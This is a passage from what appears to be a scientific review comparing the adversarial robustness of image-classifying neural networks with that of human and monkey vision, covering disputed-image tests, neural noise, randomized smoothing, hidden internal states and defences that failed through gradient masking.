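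The comparison used only two monkeys and a small sample of neurons, and its pictures were unperturbed, so it doesn't test gradients. That may explain why it seems to conflict with the control experiments. Prince and colleagues chose new weights for every recording site, so the fit could select any useful features in the network. Qian and colleagues compared the network's own way of separating cars from planes, without fitting it to the neurons. A network could have many of the right features but combine them differently from a brain. Once fitted, it would then be a good surrogate for a neuron, but a less reliable guide to which category an animal or person will report.

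### Pictures chosen for disagreement

The most direct test of category boundaries uses pictures on which networks disagree. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) proposed starting from noise and gradually changing the image until two networks confidently give it different labels. Whatever label a person gives the image, at least one network's label must differ from it. Researchers don't have to decide in advance what the picture shows, which avoids the labelling problem that arises with adversarial examples for people.

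Reznik and colleagues recount that in that first study, which used small pictures of digits and objects, people usually agreed with adversarially trained networks over standard ones. But when both networks were adversarially trained, the images were often unrecognizable. Confidently labeling a meaningless pattern is clearly a fault, but it reveals little about where a network places the boundary between a lion and a dog.

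Reznik and colleagues avoided meaningless patterns by searching among the outputs of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures of ImageNet classes. For two classifiers and two classes, A and B, they looked for a picture x that maximises

log p₁(A | x) + log p₂(B | x)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the two classifiers assign. The search adjusted only 130 numbers: 128 that control the picture's appearance and two that set the mix of the two classes. An evolutionary algorithm tried 22 candidates per generation for up to 500 generations. For each pair of classifiers and each assignment of classes, the researchers ran the search at least eight times and kept the three pictures with the strongest disagreement.

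Each of the four classifiers predicted people's choices only at chance on its own disputed pictures, although viewers largely agreed with one another. The classifiers did no better when people said they were certain, matching their answers on 48.0% to 52.6% of trials, compared with about 93% for other viewers.

Classifiers could produce these figures and still match people on most ordinary pictures. Suppose two networks each match people on 95% of ordinary two-way choices, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 9.5% of the pictures, and each will match people on half of those. The match is this low because choosing only disputed pictures removes every case in which both networks were right.

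The test can still reveal when one network is much closer to people than the other. If one network matched people on 99% of ordinary choices and the other on 95%, the first would match them on about 84% of the disputed pictures. Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating viewers whose preferences followed one of the four classifiers, with realistic variability. That classifier then predicted 85.5% to 87.9% of the simulated choices on its own disputed pictures.

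The search also makes the test severe, because it targets each classifier's mistakes. When Reznik and colleagues tested each of the four classifiers on pictures designed to divide the other three, agreement with people rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%. Much of the failure was therefore specific to the network under attack. Nobody can run the same search on an individual person, and the researchers acknowledge that people may have similar weaknesses of their own that no experiment has exposed.

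A severe test is more informative about a surrogate than an average over ordinary pictures, because an attack on a brain is also a search for extreme predictions. If a surrogate is wrong about some kinds of picture, the search may well lead to them. However, the generated pictures could be far from any photograph, while training directly constrained the classifiers' answers only for changes with an ℓ2 norm of at most 6.1. The results therefore cast more doubt on attacks with a norm of 30, like the 2023 attacks that changed what people reported, than on attacks with a norm of 2 or 3.

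### How many images count as a cat?

Salvatore and colleagues study the mismatch in another way, by measuring the variety among images that a network confidently assigns to one class. They count an image as confidently assigned to "cat", for example, if the network gives that class a probability of more than 90%. To sample such images, they follow the gradient from many random noise images, as they did for CLIP, and stop each search once the probability passes 90%.

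They then estimate how many dimensions the samples fill. If λ₁ to λ_D are the variances of the samples along D perpendicular directions, the participation ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

The ratio equals D if the variance is the same in every direction, and 1 if all the variance is in one direction. For a standard network trained on CIFAR-10, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For the photographs in one CIFAR-10 class, it was about 10. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20 for the same photographs.

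Across 18 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 for the most robust. A network with a robust accuracy of 43.21% had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class, and all its samples looked like noise to people. A network with a robust accuracy of 71.07% produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer in classes where the ratio was 140 or lower. This matters for choosing a surrogate because, if a network classifies slightly altered noise as a cat, following its gradient towards "cat" need not add anything that a person would recognise.

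To explain why high dimensionality should make a network fragile, Salvatore and colleagues model the set of accepted images as an ellipsoid with d dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to its edge is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the typical radius of the ellipsoid. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent at all, and it shrinks steadily as d grows. For CIFAR-10 pictures, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a set with few dimensions to about 50 for a set with all 3,072. That is still a distance of 7, four times the largest ℓ2 change possible within the usual budget of 8/255. The geometry gives the right trend, but real networks must be fragile for further reasons.

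The sampling method may also create part of the link with robustness. Each search starts from noise that fills all 3,072 dimensions and stops as soon as the network is confident. In a fragile network a tiny change is enough, so the samples stay close to their starting points and keep the dimensionality of the noise. Consistent with this, the searches moved almost no distance in the networks with the highest ratios. Fragility could therefore cause a high ratio as easily as a high ratio could cause fragility.

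When Salvatore and colleagues compare the network's set with the human one, their weakest step is to treat photographs of cats as the set of images that people would confidently call a cat. People also recognise cats in cartoons, pencil sketches, silhouettes and pictures with false colours, none of which appear in an ordinary collection of photographs. The network's set, by contrast, includes every image the search can reach.

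The size of the gap in dimension between people and networks depends heavily on the measure, as well as on which images we count. For example, people still recognise objects when each pixel value changes at random by about 20/255. If we add every such noisy version to the photographs of cats, the set extends in all 150,528 directions, so a strict count of independent directions makes it as high-dimensional as any network's. The participation ratio would hardly change, because it gives most weight to the directions with the most variance. If the photographs' pixel values have a typical spread of 0.25, adding the noise raises the ratio only from 20 to about 24.

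The sampled images are more reliable evidence than the comparison of dimensions. Standard networks confidently label as cats some images that look like noise to people, whatever the true dimensionality of the human set. No one has measured how low a network's dimensionality would have to fall to match people, so it is unclear whether 250 is still far too high.

A fair test would use the same procedure for people as for networks, starting from noise and changing it until viewers confidently see a cat. Researchers have no gradient to follow for people, but they could have viewers repeatedly pick the most cat-like of several images, much as Ponce and colleagues selected images by how strongly neurons fired in response. To be practical, this search would need an image generator, which would limit the results to the kinds of cat it can produce.

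## Does the variability of neurons protect the brain?

Unlike the networks used as surrogates, neurons respond differently to repeated showings of the same picture. In awake monkeys, the variance of a V1 neuron's spike count is about equal to its mean, as Dapello, Marques and colleagues describe in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020). A neuron that averages 10 spikes therefore has a standard deviation of about 3.2, and could easily fire 7 times on one showing and 13 on the next. Over very short periods, the standard deviation is larger than the mean. The V1 neurons in their data fired an average of 0.324 spikes in 25 milliseconds, which implies a standard deviation of 0.57.

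Researchers often measure variability with the Fano factor, the variance of a neuron's spike count divided by its mean. It equals 1 for events that occur at random at a fixed average rate. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) report in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* that neurons at the sensory periphery are far more consistent than those in cortex. Most of that difference has gone by the thalamus, the relay just before V1. *Spatial Attention Weakly Modulates Visual Responses in the Lateral Geniculate Nucleus* reports average Fano factors of 0.92 to 0.95 there. *Thalamus exhibits less sensory variability quenching than cortex* found that V4 was more variable than the same relay after a picture appeared, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09).

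### A tougher target or a harder search?

Neural variability could make the brain more robust, so that even an attacker who knew everything about it except the next random fluctuation would need a larger perturbation to fool it. Or it could leave the brain just as vulnerable and only make the weaknesses harder to find, because the attacker has to repeat each measurement many times. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, don't count a harder search as robustness. If a defence makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one but the attack still works equally well, the system is no more robust.

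Accuracy under attack doesn't clearly distinguish between the two possibilities. Suppose a system answers "dog" whenever a score is above zero. A photograph of a dog scores 1, and the noise in the score has a standard deviation of 1.

| Attack lowers the score by | Correct without noise | Correct with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 69% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 31% |
| 2 | 0% | 16% |

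The noisy system does better against the two stronger attacks, but only because it is sometimes right by luck. With or without noise, an attack has to lower the score by 1 before most answers are wrong. A fair test therefore has to measure how strong an attack must be to change the most common answer, as well as how often a single answer is right.

### How noise could truly protect

Noise can hide a small perturbation from later stages of processing. In a noise-free network, a later layer can respond strongly to a tiny change in its input because the change is there every time. With noise, each picture produces a distribution of possible responses, and the distributions for two similar pictures overlap. If a perturbation shifts the mean by half a standard deviation, even an ideal observer who saw one response could say which picture had caused it only 60% of the time, so a later stage can't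 respond very differently to the two pictures.

Noise also changes what a network learns. During training, the same picture produces a slightly different response each time, and the loss penalises the network whenever a response falls on the wrong side of the boundary between classes. Training therefore pushes the boundary away from the picture, and this wider margin remains even if the noise is later switched off.

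### A guarantee from noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that noise can provide real robustness. Their method takes any classifier, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and records the answer. It repeats this many times and returns the most common answer. Let pA be the probability of the most common answer and pB the probability of the runner-up. No perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below R can then change the result, where

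R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two points are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof looks for the classifier that would suffer most from a given perturbation δ while still giving its top answer with probability pA on the noisy original. This turns out to be a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that worst case, the probability of the top answer falls to

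Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z. With only two classes, the top answer stays on top as long as this value is above one half, which gives the formula for R. The same expression limits the damage to a single noisy look. In the example, a perturbation of norm 0.32 can't reduce the probability of the top answer from 90% to less than 74%.

The guaranteed perturbations are much smaller than the noise. In a 224 × 224 colour picture, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical norm of 194, about 300 times the radius of 0.64. More noise can extend the guarantee, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues report these results on ImageNet:

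| Guaranteed ℓ2 radius | Noise (σ) | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Pictures provably right within the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

The theorem doesn't apply directly to brains, because much of their noise arises in the neurons rather than in the picture. One could apply it to the activity at a noisy stage instead, at least if the noise there were Gaussian and equally strong in every direction. The guarantee would then cover changes in activity, and to guarantee anything about pixels, we would also need to know how much the earlier stages can amplify a small change to the picture. Nobody has measured that.

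Cohen and colleagues also prove that the method does not make a linear classifier more robust, because its most common answer under noise is the answer it would have given without noise, as in the dog example. Noise protects a system by smoothing out jagged boundaries between categories. If the brain's boundaries are already smooth, noise while someone is looking at a picture adds little protection.

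### A simulated V1

To test noise inside a network, Dapello and colleagues replaced the first layers of ResNet-50 with a fixed simulation of V1. The simulation contained 512 types of unit that respond to edges of various sizes and orientations, with properties drawn from recordings of real neurons. They added random noise to each unit's response, with a variance equal to the response, scaled to match the spike counts of V1 neurons. They trained the rest of the network on ImageNet as usual and attacked the whole system with PGD.

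| Network | Ordinary pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 16.4% |
| With simulated V1 | 71.7% | 51.1% |
| With simulated V1 but no noise | 74.3% | 20.5% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 62.4% | 52.3% |

Noise was clearly the most important feature of the simulated V1. Without it, the simulated V1 was only about 4 points more robust than the standard network. But adding noise alone to the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50 gave less than half of the total improvement on a combined test of attacks and everyday corruptions such as blur. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Researchers Fight Noise by Turning to Biology*, Joel Dapello said that why the noise interacts with the other features is "a pretty open question". The simulation also predicted the responses of real V1 neurons about equally well with and without noise, so a better match to V1 doesn't by itself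 explain the extra robustness.

To average over the noise, the researchers computed the gradient for ten random draws at each step of PGD and moved in the average direction. With a budget of 1/255, this reduced accuracy to 30.3%, compared with 36.4% for an attack that used one draw per step. When they tried other settings and up to 128 draws per step on 500 pictures, accuracy fell only a little further, to 26.0%, while a standard network scored 0.8%. It therefore seems unlikely that the gain in robustness arose merely because the noise disrupted the attack.

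Another test supports the idea of a wider margin. The researchers trained the network with noise but switched the noise off for both the attack and the test, and the network kept more than half of its gain in robustness. The attacker had exact gradients in this case but still did worse than against a standard network.

However, these attacks allowed only tiny changes to the pictures. The accuracies under attack in the table are averages over six attacks, the strongest of which allowed an ℓ∞ change of 1/255 or an ℓ2 norm of 0.6. At 4/255, the network with the simulated V1 fell nearly to chance, while the four adversarially trained networks described earlier still classified 42% to 62% of pictures correctly. Noise of this kind might explain why people resist extremely faint perturbations, but it can't explain robustness to larger ones unless the brain uses it much better than the model does.

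### Overlapping clouds

In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) tested for the overlap directly. They showed noisy networks the same picture many times, with and without adversarial perturbations, and trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets of responses apart. The classifier often failed when the perturbations were weak, so the two clouds of responses overlapped. As the perturbations grew stronger, the clouds separated and the networks made more mistakes.

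A network with adversarial training kept its responses to slightly altered copies of a picture close together from layer to layer. In the noisy networks, these responses spread out, but so did the responses to repeated showings of the unaltered picture.

Accuracy under attack was highest at an intermediate amount of noise. With very little noise, an attacked picture fell outside the cloud of the original. With a lot, the clouds of different classes also began to merge, so accuracy on ordinary pictures fell. The exact type of noise mattered much less than the amount, since noise of equal strength in every unit gave nearly as much robustness as noise that grew with the response.

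The researchers found the same pattern in a network that recognises spoken words, with noise added to a simulation of the ear. The network was nearly as robust as an adversarially trained version, and it again kept some of the benefit when the noise was switched off. For these accuracy tests, they averaged the gradient over eight noise draws at each attack step.

The measured overlap may be somewhat too high. For the ImageNet and speech networks, the linear classifier had to find a faint difference among 5,000 measurements using only thousands of noisy examples. A later layer, trained on far more data, might detect a difference that the classifier missed.

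### Does the shape of the noise matter?

Those simulations gave every unit its own independent noise. In real cortex, neurons often fluctuate together, and Preble and colleagues asked in June 2026 whether such correlations help. They used a small network with six layers, trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of grey pictures of clothes 28 pixels square. The method went like this:

1. They attacked the training pictures and recorded how each attack changed the activity of the second layer.
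2. They generated noise that varied most in the directions in which the attacks had moved the activity, including the tendency of units to change together.
3. They added this noise to the second layer and retrained the later layers on unaltered pictures.

For comparison, they made one version with independent noise of the same strength in every unit and another where the strength varied between units. All three versions had the same total variance. The table shows accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.16, or about 41/255.

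| Attack | No noise | Independent, equal strength | Independent, unequal strength | Correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD (PGD with automatic step sizes) | 0% | 4% | 8% | 33% |
| PGD | 0% | 9% | 13% | 35% |
| One gradient step | 16% | 35% | 39% | 50% |
| Square Attack (no gradients) | 6% | 59% | 71% | 75% |

Correlated noise was best against all four attacks at this budget, but when noise was added in the first layer, independent noise of unequal strength worked better against moderate attacks. Adversarial training also beat correlated noise, by 74% to 57% against PGD at a budget of 0.1.

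A brain is unlikely to shape its neurons' noise using adversarial attacks, because it has never encountered any. But Preble and colleagues got similar protection when they derived the correlations from the network's responses to ordinary random noise in the pictures. They acknowledge that their method still needs clean and altered versions of the same picture, and they leave open whether neurons could learn such correlations by themselves.

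Preble and colleagues don't describe any attack that averaged over the noise, so the accuracies in the table may be too high. PGD did more damage than a single gradient step and more than the gradient-free Square Attack, so two common signs of misleading gradients are absent. An attack with averaging could still do better, and it might narrow the gap between correlated and independent noise.

The Square Attack results show that noise can mislead a tester. Without noise, this attack was nearly as effective as AutoPGD. With independent noise of equal strength, it left accuracy at 59%, while AutoPGD reduced it to 4%. An attacker limited to queries would have thought the network was robust when it was hardly robust at all. Researchers face a similar problem when they test a brain by showing pictures and keeping the changes that seem to work.

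### Averaging the noise away

Attackers can remove much of the effect of noise by averaging a system's gradients over random draws, because this average is the gradient of the system's average response. Averaging is slow with real neurons, but on a computer ten draws take only ten times as much computation as one.

Athalye and colleagues broke two defences that relied on randomness by averaging over the random changes. Stochastic activation pruning randomly switched off some of the units in each layer, and its inventors had tested it only against single-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues fixed a numerical problem in the gradients and averaged over ten draws at each of many steps. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031, which is about 8/255. The other defence randomly resized each ImageNet picture and placed it at a random position in a larger frame.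 Its inventors had reported an accuracy of 32.8% under their strongest attack, but averaging reduced this to 0.0%.

Athalye and colleagues ruled out luck as the cause of these failures by repeating both tests with a stricter rule, under which an attack succeeded only if the system was wrong ten times out of ten. Accuracy was still below 10% for pruning at the larger budget and 0.0% for resizing. Two years later, Sabuncu (2020) still listed pruning as an effective defence in *Intelligence plays dice*, while arguing that randomness is essential to intelligence.

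The simulated V1, by contrast, kept much of its robustness under averaging. One likely reason is that the layers after it learned with noise from the start. Sabuncu notes that pruning can be applied to a network after training, in which case the later layers never adapt to the noise.

The brain averages too, which could undo the overlap that protects the noisy networks. Suppose that a perturbation shifts each of 1,000 neurons in the same direction by 0.3 standard deviations of its noise. This shift is hard to detect in any one neuron. If the noise is independent across neurons, averaging them reduces it by a factor of √1,000, or about 32, and the shift becomes about 9.5 standard deviations of the remaining noise. Averaging over time has a similar effect, because a neuron that fires at a steady rate gives a more reliable spike count over 200 milliseconds than over 25.

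Shared noise limits this. If the noise of every pair of neurons has a correlation of 0.1, the same average has about ten times as much noise, and the shift is only 0.94 standard deviations. *Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic sensory encoding* notes that shared variability may not average out, and found that the shared component was larger in V1 neurons than in those in other areas, and largest when the animals were least alert.

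But if shared noise varies along the direction that separates dogs from cats, it hides perturbations in that direction and also makes dogs and cats harder to tell apart. Noise in other directions doesn't impair recognition, but it can't hide a perturbation that makes a dog look more like a cat, so its main benefit would come from training later stages to ignore the directions that don't matter.

Some of the variability may not be noise to the brain. *Cortical state contributions to neuronal response variability in the early visual cortex* examined 154 neurons in anaesthetised cats and found that some responded much more consistently than others. The study related this variability to the overall state of the cortex. If later areas have access to that state, they could correct for part of the variability, and that part would no longer make two pictures harder to tell apart.

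Guo and colleagues also found perturbations that strongly changed the responses of IT sites in monkeys, despite the noise. However, they compared changes in the average response with how much responses vary between pictures, not between showings of the same picture, so their measure doesn't show how reliably the rest of the brain could detect a change on a single showing.

In the paired comparisons by Veerabadran and colleagues, perturbations of 2/255 shifted the evidence from a single look by 7% of the noise, as estimated from people's choices. The clouds for the two copies must therefore have overlapped almost completely by the time people made a choice, as the protective account predicts. But a better attack of the same size might have produced a larger shift.

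### What an experiment on neurons would have to vary

Testing whether variability protects the brain mainly requires changing the noise in real neurons without changing their average responses. If the average responses change too, so do the gradients, and any difference in robustness could come from the noise or the gradients. This is difficult to do with natural changes in variability. *Size tuning of neural response variability in laminar circuits* shows that the Fano factor in monkey V1 depends on stimulus size and cortical layer, but size also affects how strongly neurons fire. Attention barely changes the Fano factor in the thalamus, and drowsiness changes many things besides noise.

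Adding noise artificially would give more control. An experimenter could use light to make neurons in a monkey's visual cortex fluctuate at random while the animal identifies pictures, and adjust the stimulation until the neurons' average responses match those without stimulation. In some sessions each group of neurons would receive its own random pattern, and in others all groups would share one, with the same total variance. Because stimulation can only add to existing noise, the experiment could show whether more noise protects the brain but couldn't show what would happen without any.

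Researchers would have to adapt the attack to each condition by fitting a new surrogate to recordings made with the added noise, using enough repeated showings that more would not improve the attack. They would then find the smallest change to a picture that makes the monkey's most common answer wrong. If the change has to be larger when there is more noise, the noise protects the brain. If the same size of change still works and only the number of showings needed to design the attack goes up, the noise just makes the weakness harder to find.

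Such an experiment would still miss any protection that noise gives through learning, because an adult monkey's visual system has already developed with noise. To test for this, researchers could teach two groups of monkeys the same new categories, add noise for only one group, and then test both groups on adversarial images with the added noise off. If brains learn as the simulated V1 network did, the monkeys that trained with extra noise should be harder to fool.

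## Does the brain look robust only because its inner states are hidden?

Besides noise, limited access would make a brain's weaknesses hard to find. An attacker can read the activity of every unit in a network and compute every gradient, whereas researchers can record only a tiny fraction of a brain's neurons and have no gradients. The hidden-states hypothesis is that this difference in access accounts for the whole gap in robustness between people and networks. On this hypothesis, people would fail as easily as a standard network if somebody could run PGD on them. The alternative is that brains really are more robust, so that even an attacker with complete knowledge would need to make larger changes to a picture. Elsayed and colleagues left both possibilities open for people who can look at a picture for as long as they like.

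Both views predict that attacks on people will improve as access improves, because an attacker with incomplete knowledge can always miss the best perturbation. They differ on where the improvement will stop. Dapello and colleagues found that a standard network named fewer than 1% of ImageNet pictures correctly when each pixel value could change by 1/255, an ℓ2 norm of at most 1.5. If hidden states explain everything, attacks on people should eventually work at about that size. The best guide network in the 2023 experiment by Gaziv and colleagues needed a norm of 30, about 20 times as much, to stop 90% of human answers from naming the original category. (People had an easier task, with nine broad categories instead of 1,000 narrow ones.)

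If people are truly robust, the norm needed for an attack will level off well above 1.5. But it could also level off because surrogates have stopped improving, so a plateau wouldn't settle the question. There is no sign of a plateau yet. For example, the effect that Guo and colleagues measured on monkey neurons grew 2.7-fold in four days as their surrogate improved.

### Attacking a network as if it were a brain

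We can test part of the hypothesis by hiding a network's inner workings from the attacker and checking how robust the network looks. Elsayed and colleagues did this by testing their pictures on two networks they had not used to design the pictures. One, an Inception V3, had trained partly on adversarial pictures. The table gives each network's accuracy with the designed pattern upright and, as a control, flipped.

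| Hidden network and pattern | Pets | Spiders and snakes | Vegetables |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet V2 50, upright | 8.7% | 9.4% | 13% |
| ResNet V2 50, flipped | 93% | 91% | 85% |
| Inception V3, upright | 6.0% | 6.9% | 17% |
| Inception V3, flipped | 95% | 92% | 94% |

The ten networks used in the design scored 0% on the upright versions, but only because the researchers had discarded every picture that failed to fool all ten. The other two networks, which were hidden, scored between 6% and 17%, so hiding them gave very little protection. These two networks' accuracy was 72 to 89 percentage points lower with the upright pattern than with the flipped one. For people who saw the pictures for less than a tenth of a second, the difference was 4 to 9 points.

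The other experiments on people give the same result at smaller budgets. Gaziv and colleagues compared the errors of the guide network, a second network of the same type, and people on the same pictures. When the networks were standard, the second was less sensitive than the guide but still very sensitive, while people hardly reacted. When the networks were adversarially trained, the two were closer in sensitivity. In the paired comparisons by Veerabadran and colleagues, a network that had not been used to make the perturbations followed them on 85.3% of trials at a budget of 2/255, and people followed them on 52%.

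The attackers had no access to the test networks' gradients either, yet those networks failed far more often than people. Hidden inner states therefore can't fully explain why the brain looks robust.

However, unlike people, the test networks resembled the surrogates in design and training, so they probably shared many of the surrogates' weaknesses. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that a brain looks robust because its inner states are hidden and it is also unlike any surrogate.

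The CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues show how much hidden gradients could matter. Their attack lowered the target network's accuracy by 37.3 points when it used the network's own gradients, 23.1 points when it used those of an independently trained copy, and 1.3 points when it used those of a standard network. The two transfer attacks therefore understated the damage by factors of 1.6 and 29, although the target was equally hidden from both. If the factor for people were 1.6, a full attack would raise their errors by about 6 to 14 points, instead of the 4 to 9 measured. If it were 29, a full attack could make people misname everything. This is only a crude illustration, and nobody knows which factor is closer to the truth for a brain.

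To tell whether a network is robust or its adversarial examples are just harder to find, researchers usually compare white-box results with transfer results, as *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains. They can't make this comparison for people because they have only transfer results.

### What would access to the inner states add?

PGD works backwards through a network's layers. If Jₖ is a table of how strongly each unit in layer k responds to small changes in the layer below, the gradient for the pixels is

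∇ₓL = J₁ᵀ J₂ᵀ … Jₙᵀ ∇L

where the last term is the gradient of the loss with respect to the final layer. An error in any one of the tables can spoil the whole product.

Recordings of intermediate states help an attacker fill in these tables one at a time. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of 1,000 units below it, and the attacker can record all of them without noise. The attacker can then calculate every weight exactly from the responses to 1,000 sufficiently varied pictures. An attacker who sees only the final answer has to work out the weights of all the layers together. Recording only 20 of the 1,000 inputs is much less useful, because the other 980 also affect the result. Recordings from IT cover a far smaller share than that.

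An attacker can also aim at a hidden layer instead of the answer. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes an attack by Sabour and colleagues that starts with two pictures of different classes, x and xₜ. It looks for a small change to x that makes the activity in a chosen layer resemble the activity that xₜ produces:

minimise ‖h(x + δ) − h(xₜ)‖ over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

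Here h gives the activations of the chosen layer. The pictures that Sabour and colleagues reconstructed from the altered activity looked like xₜ. The method in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) can target any pattern of activity, even one that no real picture produces. At every layer, *FDA* (2019) weakens the activations that support the current answer and strengthens the others, so it doesn't need a target.

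Attacks like these can avoid gradient problems in the later layers because they don't pass through those layers. They also suit neuroscience, where researchers can record from the middle of the system. When Yuan and colleagues altered human faces so that 22 neurons would respond as they do to monkey faces, they were in effect attacking a hidden layer, though they had to use a surrogate.

But an attack that fools one stage of a system need not fool the others. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) trained a linear classifier on each layer of a ResNet-152 to label CIFAR-10 pictures. Attacking one layer with a budget of 8/255 reduced that layer's accuracy to zero but left distant layers mostly unaffected. Early, middle and late layers formed three rough groups, and attacks on one group rarely fooled the others. When the attack targeted the network's final output,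 the probability of the wrong class rose only in the last few layers, so if the network labelled a dog as a car, the classifiers on its middle layers still labelled it a dog.

If brains work similarly, a picture that strongly changes activity at one stage may barely affect other stages or the animal's choice. However, each of these attacks targeted a single layer, and an attacker who can read all the layers can target them all at once.

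### Defences that only hid their gradients

Several defences for networks once looked strong only because of gradient masking. *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (Nayebi and Ganguli, 2017) describes an early example, in which networks were trained so that their units mostly operate near the limits of their range. The idea was based on how the branches of a neuron combine signals. The paper reported "unprecedented robustness" on handwritten digits without adversarial training.

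*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) recounts that Brendel and Bethge soon found that the attacks had failed because of the limits of computer arithmetic. A unit near the limit of its output barely responds to small changes in its input, so its gradient is tiny. For example, a unit with the common S-shaped response 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) has an output about two billionths below 1 at z = 20. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to exactly 1, and the usual formula for the slope then gives zero. This leaves the attacker with no slope to follow, although the true slope is slightly above zero. The attacks worked once Brendel and Bethge stabilised the calculation.

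In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the team broke six of those completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and their reported robustness held up.

One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Most small changes to the pixel leave the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when the network processed a picture, but replaced its sudden steps with gradual ramps when they computed the gradient. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a budget of about 8/255, whereas the inventors' own attack had left it at 50%. The inventors had measured 80%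 accuracy when they combined the encoding with adversarial training, but the new attack reduced this to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training without the encoding.

There had been a warning sign. Pictures designed on a different network had already reduced the 80% to 67%, although an attacker who knows the target should never do worse than one who doesn't. Athalye and colleagues list four other signs of masking:

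- One-step attacks work better than attacks with many steps.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.
- The attack fails on some pictures even with an unlimited budget.

A defence can show none of these signs and still mask its gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise treating the list as a sufficient test, especially for defences that add noise.

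### A defence modelled on eye movements

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's 2024 defence is closer to the question about brains, because it uses both intermediate states and an idea from biology. The eye makes tiny involuntary movements even when a person stares at one point, so the brain never receives a single fixed image. The defence imitates this by giving the network four copies of each picture, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, each with random noise and small random shifts in position, contrast and colour.

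The network then combines the answers of its intermediate layers. A plain average would let an attacker win by fooling one layer very strongly. Suppose that two layers give "dog" scores of 4 and 3 and "car" scores of 2 and 1, while a third, attacked layer gives "dog" 0 and "car" 20. The averages are 2.3 for "dog" and 7.7 for "car", so the attacked layer decides the answer. The defence uses a rule called CrossMax instead:

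1. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. "Dog" now has 0, 0 and −20, and "car" has −2, −2 and 0.
2. It subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, which changes nothing in this example.
3. For each class, it takes a middling score, such as the median or the third highest. The median is 0 for "dog" and −2 for "car", so the answer is "dog".

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their network, without any adversarial training, reached a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The CIFAR-10 result would have put the network among the top three in the public ranking, although it comes from only 128 pictures and so has a standard error of about 4 points. The CIFAR-100 result was 5 points above the record. Attacks on the network also produced changes that people could recognise as features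 of the target class. The researchers proposed that a network whose adversarial examples usually make sense to people will also be robust.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, showed that most of this robustness came from gradient masking. The loss around a picture was full of spikes, largely because of the random changes to the input. When they modified the network so that it was certain to have adversarial examples, the original test found only 60% of them, so the test was too weak to trust.

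Their main trick was to replace CrossMax with a plain average while they designed the attack. They ran PGD on that version and then tried the resulting pictures on the complete defence. They also averaged the gradient over up to 100 random draws. The table shows robust accuracy at 8/255 on 100 pictures from each collection.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
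| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD designed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Two adapted attacks combined | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The fourth row is the most relevant to brains. Attacks using gradients from a slightly different network were far more effective than attacks using the defended network's own gradients.

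The first version of this study used the attack that Fort found had exceeded its own perturbation limit. The table gives the corrected results. Fort measured more than 20% robustness on CIFAR-100, but this doesn't conflict with the corrected results because it came from a stronger network and a different attack.

Zhang and colleagues could not test the network that had scored 72% because its inventors had not released it, so they trained a weaker version from the public code. That version still scored about 11% on CIFAR-10 under attack, while a standard network in the public ranking scores 0%. The defence may therefore provide a little real robustness, but much less than the AutoAttack result implied.

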